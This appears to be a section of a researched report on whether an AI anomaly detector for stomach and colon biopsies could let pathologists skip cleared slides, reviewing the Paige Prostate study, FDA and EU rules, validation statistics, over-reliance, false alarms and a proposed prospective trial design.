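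A shared test on tissue could start with the mouse liver images, because Graf and colleagues have published them with annotations and code. Other teams could leave each kind of liver damage out of the training data in turn, which would test their detectors on more than dying cells and artefacts.

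## What would a hospital need before relying on it?

Before a hospital stops reading the biopsies that the detector clears, it needs evidence from biopsies that nobody had diagnosed when the detector scored them. The evidence in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* is retrospective, meaning that pathologists had already diagnosed every slide, and it includes extra archive cases of uncommon diseases. Pathologists outlined the diseased areas and looked at heatmaps, but they did not diagnose any cases with the detector's help, so the study cannot show whether it would make them faster, more accurate or less careful.

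As of December 2026, there appears to be no prospective test of the detector and no product or regulatory approval based on it. In its 2024 press release, LMU said the model still needed improvement and that pathologists would have to confirm the diseases it identified.

### Pathology AI in routine use

Anomaly detectors do not seem to have reached routine diagnostics yet, but some other pathology AI has. By about mid-2024, pathologists at three English hospitals had reported 1,049 prostate biopsy cases with the help of a commercial AI system, and at least two of the hospitals have since adopted it for routine use. Dippel is therefore too sweeping when he writes in his October 2025 thesis that pathology AI has not yet moved into routine diagnostics.

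Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) describe this work, the ARTICULATE PRO study, in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. The system, Paige Prostate, marks slides that look suspicious for cancer and suggests a grade for the tumour. The hospitals introduced it in stages. Pathologists first worked without it to provide a baseline. After a short pilot, they diagnosed each case on their own, locked their answer and then looked at the AI's output. In the last stage, they could view the output at any time.

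The middle stage shows the AI's effect on diagnoses most clearly, because it compares diagnoses of the same case before and after the AI's input. If the pathologist and the AI disagreed on something important, the pathologist ordered an extra stain or asked a colleague. Pathologists changed their diagnosis in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%). Nineteen of these changes were to the grade of a cancer, and the other two were from benign to cancer or suspected cancer. Panels at the hospitals judged that five of the changes (1.3% of all cases) could have affected treatment.

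To measure the effect on workload, Browning and colleagues compared the last stage with the baseline:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases without AI | 303 | 136 | 125 |
| Cases with AI | 336 | 157 | 111 |
| Adjusted change in time to report | −30.1 hours | +6.4 hours | −28.9 hours |
| Cases needing antibody stains, without AI | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases needing antibody stains, with AI | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |

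The time saving is statistically significant only at hospital A. Nobody assigned cases to the two stages at random, so something else that changed between them could explain part of the difference. At hospital C, for example, only two of the four pathologists in the last stage also took part in the baseline. The fall in antibody stains is more convincing because it occurred at all three hospitals. But no independent panel re-read the cases, so the study cannot show whether any of the skipped stains would have revealed a cancer.

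Paige, which makes the system, helped design the study but did not analyse the data. Two co-authors had worked for Paige. The pathologists were all prostate specialists, and the AI might help general pathologists more.

The Paige Prostate study is a good example of how to test the Berlin detector in routine clinical work. It offers little support for letting the detector clear slides without a pathologist, because Paige Prostate looks for one cancer in one organ and pathologists still read every case.

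Paige Pan Cancer comes closer to the Berlin detector in scope. Paige built it on the Virchow foundation model to flag invasive cancer in 16 types of tissue, including stomach and colon. In *Using artificial intelligence to prioritize pathology samples*, Rienda, Vale and colleagues (2024) tested a beta version retrospectively on 62 cases at a laboratory in Portugal, using one archived slide per case. Only 31 of the cases were biopsies; the rest came from larger operations.

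The system flagged 14 of 15 malignant biopsies (93.3%) and cleared 14 of the 16 others (87.5%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. The one malignant biopsy it missed was a bladder tumour that had not invaded the tissue below, which the system is not designed to find.

The system classified all four stomach and colon biopsies correctly. One came from a colon with chronic active inflammation, but a negative result was correct because the system is designed to detect only cancer.

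In one of the larger specimens, the system flagged a prostate that had originally been reported as free of cancer. Extra stains revealed a tumour about a millimetre across, but the system had marked benign glands elsewhere on the slide. Rienda and colleagues counted this as correct, although the system may have flagged the tissue for the wrong reason. Two false alarms came from tissue that the laboratory had not fixed properly. Poor fixation could also raise an anomaly score.

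Developers have also tested pre-screening tools for colon biopsies on archived slides. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence-based prescreening of large-bowel biopsies* describes CAIMAN, a supervised system that sorts biopsies into typical, non-neoplastic and neoplastic. Its developers tested it retrospectively on slides from Britain and Portugal.

### What American rules allow

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places software that helps pathologists read slides in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. The federal rule, *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* (eCFR), requires the label to state that the software is an adjunct and that pathologists should use it together with a "complete standard of care evaluation" of the slide image.

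A hospital that left cleared slides unread would be going against that label. A company would probably need a new kind of authorisation to sell the Berlin detector for this purpose. The existing category would more easily cover a detector that reorders the queue or checks finished reports, since a pathologist would still read every slide.

Even then, the category may be a poor fit, because its FDA entry describes software that detects and diagnoses "lesions suspicious for cancer", and colitis and worm infections are not such lesions.

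The products on the market have narrow tasks. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reports in *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) that the FDA had authorised 51 AI devices in pathology-related fields by April 2026, but only seven analysed whole slide images. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* examines four. Paige Prostate, authorised in 2021, and Galen Second Read, authorised in 2025, detect prostate cancer. ArteraAI Prostate estimates how a patient's prostate cancer will develop, and Genius Cervical AI screens cells from the cervix.

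FDA authorisation does not mean that a device has improved patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined all 1,357 AI devices the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and only three had trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

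The figure of 34 is approximate. Abulibdeh and colleagues' table classes four of the 34 trials as retrospective, which would leave 30. But they found the trials through links in FDA documents to one American registry, so they could have missed trials registered elsewhere. ARTICULATE PRO, for example, is in a different registry. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, so the overall percentage is a poor guide to pathology. Even if the true number were several times higher, a hospital could not assume that an authorised device had been tested in a prospective trial.

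### What European rules require

In the European Union, software that diagnoses disease from tissue slides falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. If the software helps diagnose cancer, a notified body (an independent organisation that checks devices against the rules) normally has to assess it before a company can sell it. The regulation also lets a hospital build and use its own device under certain conditions, but the hospital can't supply it to other institutions. So the Charité could have a simpler route to using its own detector than a hospital that wanted to buy it.

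The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in devices that need a notified body's assessment. Lawmakers have delayed the deadline for high-risk AI embedded in products to 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* says this date covers in vitro diagnostics. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

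By then, developers may face different rules. The amended act lets the European Commission limit the act's requirements where the law on a type of product already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the diagnostics regulation. That proposal was still open to change in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The diagnostics regulation still applies during these delays, so a company would have to meet it before selling the detector.

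### Why "anything unusual" is hard to validate

A company with a prostate cancer detector can collect a few hundred prostate cancers and count how many the detector finds. The same approach quickly becomes impractical for a detector of unusual findings. By the rule of three, researchers would need to test about 60 slides of a disease without a miss to show that the detector misses no more than 5% of such slides. To do this for all 55 diseases in the Charité cohort, they would need about 3,300 anomalous slides, more than 16 times as many as the study had.

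The American rule requires a study of pathologists working with and without the software, with enough cases in each clinically relevant subset to estimate performance and its margin of error. It does not require separate results for every diagnosis, so a company could propose broader groups, such as carcinomas, lymphomas and chronic inflammation. That would make the study feasible, but a detector can perform well on average across a group while missing every case of one disease in it.

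The rule also requires the label to describe situations in which the software may fail. For the Berlin detector, the label would have to list the four subtle colon diseases. That warning helps a patient only if a pathologist reads the slide and can look for signs such as a thickened collagen band.

Which findings count as unusual also depends on the hospital. The Berlin detector treats ten findings as common because they were common at the Charité. A hospital in a region where worm infections are widespread might see these infections every week, and the detector would keep flagging a diagnosis the hospital already expects. A company would have to settle the list of common findings before testing, and each new hospital would have to check that the list suits its patients.

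### Trusting a cleared result too much

Eight of the 11 pathologists in ARTICULATE PRO answered a survey at the end of the study. Together they ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function, and all eight agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas.

The data from the middle stage are less reassuring. The AI found nothing suspicious in 54 cases, but the final diagnosis in 11 of them (20%) was not benign. Two were cancers, and the other nine were small areas that looked suspicious but were not conclusive. Pathologists often disagree about this category, and the developers had not trained the AI to recognise it separately. The percentage is also high partly because most of the patients had cancer.

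In the last stage, when pathologists could see the AI's output from the start, only 6 of 120 unflagged cases (5%) had a non-benign final diagnosis. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have examined cases more closely in the middle stage, and that chance or the vague diagnostic category may have contributed. Over-reliance on the AI could produce the same pattern. The study treated the pathologist's final diagnosis as correct, so if a pathologist trusted a negative result and overlooked a tumour, the case would count as a success for the AI. It is not possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

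One case shows how having AI available can change a pathologist's behaviour. The pathologist had noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering an antibody stain. Knowing that the AI would check the slide, the pathologist recorded a benign diagnosis first. The AI flagged the area, and the stain confirmed a low-grade cancer. The 21 changed cases include this one, although without AI the pathologist would apparently have ordered the stain anyway. If the AI had not flagged the area, the pathologist might have left the diagnosis as benign.

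Pathologists could find it harder to avoid relying on the Berlin detector's cleared results because its misses would be so rare. At the stomach threshold for 99% sensitivity, about one in 470 cleared slides would show an anomaly. A pathologist who reads hundreds of cleared slides without finding anything will probably start to read them faster.

### Too many false alarms

False alarms can teach staff to ignore warnings. In ARTICULATE PRO's middle stage, the AI flagged 16 of 39 benign cases at hospital A (41%) and 6 of 26 at hospital B (23%). In the last stage, it flagged 0% to 18% of benign cases, depending on the hospital.

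Part of the reason is that a prostate case has about eight slides, and one flagged slide is enough to flag the case. If the AI wrongly flags 5% of benign slides and the errors are independent, the share of benign cases with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

An example from outside pathology is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

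These figures measure the burden of false alarms but not whether staff began to ignore them. All eight English pathologists who answered the survey said they would use the AI if they had it, seven of them for every case, so the false alarms did not seem to deter them. But they were experienced volunteers with an interest in AI, so they may have been more patient with it than most of their colleagues would be.

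The larger problem with the Berlin colon detector is that a pathologist would have almost no reason to treat a flagged slide differently from any other. At 99% sensitivity, 10.4% of flagged biopsies would be anomalous, compared with 10% of all biopsies. A flag on a stomach slide would be more informative, but there would still be about four false alarms for every anomaly.

### A trial of cleared slides

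A hospital would need a trial on consecutive, unselected biopsies from several hospitals to find out whether pathologists can skip the slides the detector clears. The detector would score every slide, but pathologists would diagnose each case without seeing the scores, so no patient would depend on the AI during the trial.

Because scanners and stains can shift the scores, each hospital could first adjust the threshold using a few hundred of its own common slides, but would then have to keep it fixed. The adjustment determines roughly what share of common slides the detector clears, but only the trial can show how many anomalies it misses.

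Experts would then re-read all the cleared slides without knowing the original diagnosis, to find any disease that both the pathologist and the detector had overlooked. The laboratory should mix in some flagged slides so that the experts do not expect every slide to be harmless. For cleared colon slides, it should also add stains that reveal collagen and spirochaetes.

The size of the trial depends on the miss rate the hospitals will accept. Suppose they set the limit at 1% of anomalies. By the rule of three, a detector that flags 300 anomalies without a miss meets this limit with about 95% confidence. However, a good detector would often fail a trial this small. One with a true miss rate of 0.2% would have only about a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of flagging all 300.

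A larger trial can allow a few misses. If there are n anomalies and the true miss rate is m, the expected number of misses is λ = nm. The probability of two misses or fewer is approximately

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2)

A detector with a miss rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of missing two or fewer of 630 anomalies (λ = 6.3). Two misses or fewer would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. A good detector, with a miss rate of 0.2%, would pass this test 87% of the time (λ = 1.26).

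If 10% of biopsies are anomalous, finding 630 anomalies would take 6,300 biopsies. The stomach and colon have separate detectors, and each needs its own 6,300, for a total of 12,600. Five hospitals that each examine 3,000 stomach and colon biopsies a year could collect them in about ten months. If the detectors cleared the same shares of slides as the Berlin detectors did at 100% sensitivity, the experts would have to re-read about 2,300 cleared slides, nearly all from the stomach.

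The Berlin detectors might well fail this trial. Even at the thresholds at which they caught every anomaly in the Charité cohort, their expected miss rate for new anomalies is about 1%, and a detector with that rate would pass only 5% of the time. Before the trial, the researchers would have to improve the detectors or lower the thresholds further, which would clear fewer slides.

The hospitals would probably want a stricter limit for cancer. If malignant tumours make up the same share of anomalies as in the Charité cohort, the 12,600 biopsies would include about 570 of them. If the AI flagged them all, the upper limit on its miss rate for cancer would be about 0.5%. The evidence for any single hospital would be weaker, because each of the five would have only 126 anomalies per organ. If the AI missed none of those 126, its true miss rate for that organ at that hospital could still be up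 to 2.4%.

A trial in the background cannot detect over-reliance, because pathologists never see the scores. In a second stage, pathologists could see the scores immediately for a random half of the cases, and for the other half only after locking in their diagnosis. If they overlook more anomalies on slides the detector cleared when they see the scores first, they are relying on it too much. Such anomalies are rare, so the researchers would have to add known examples of them to get an answer in a reasonable time.

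If pathologists then stopped reading the slides the AI cleared, the hospital would have to keep checking some of them, since a new scanner or a change of stain could raise the miss rate. Checking only a small share would detect such a change slowly. If the AI cleared 3,000 slides a year and missed an anomaly in ten of them, a hospital that checked a random 10% of the cleared slides would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten within a year.
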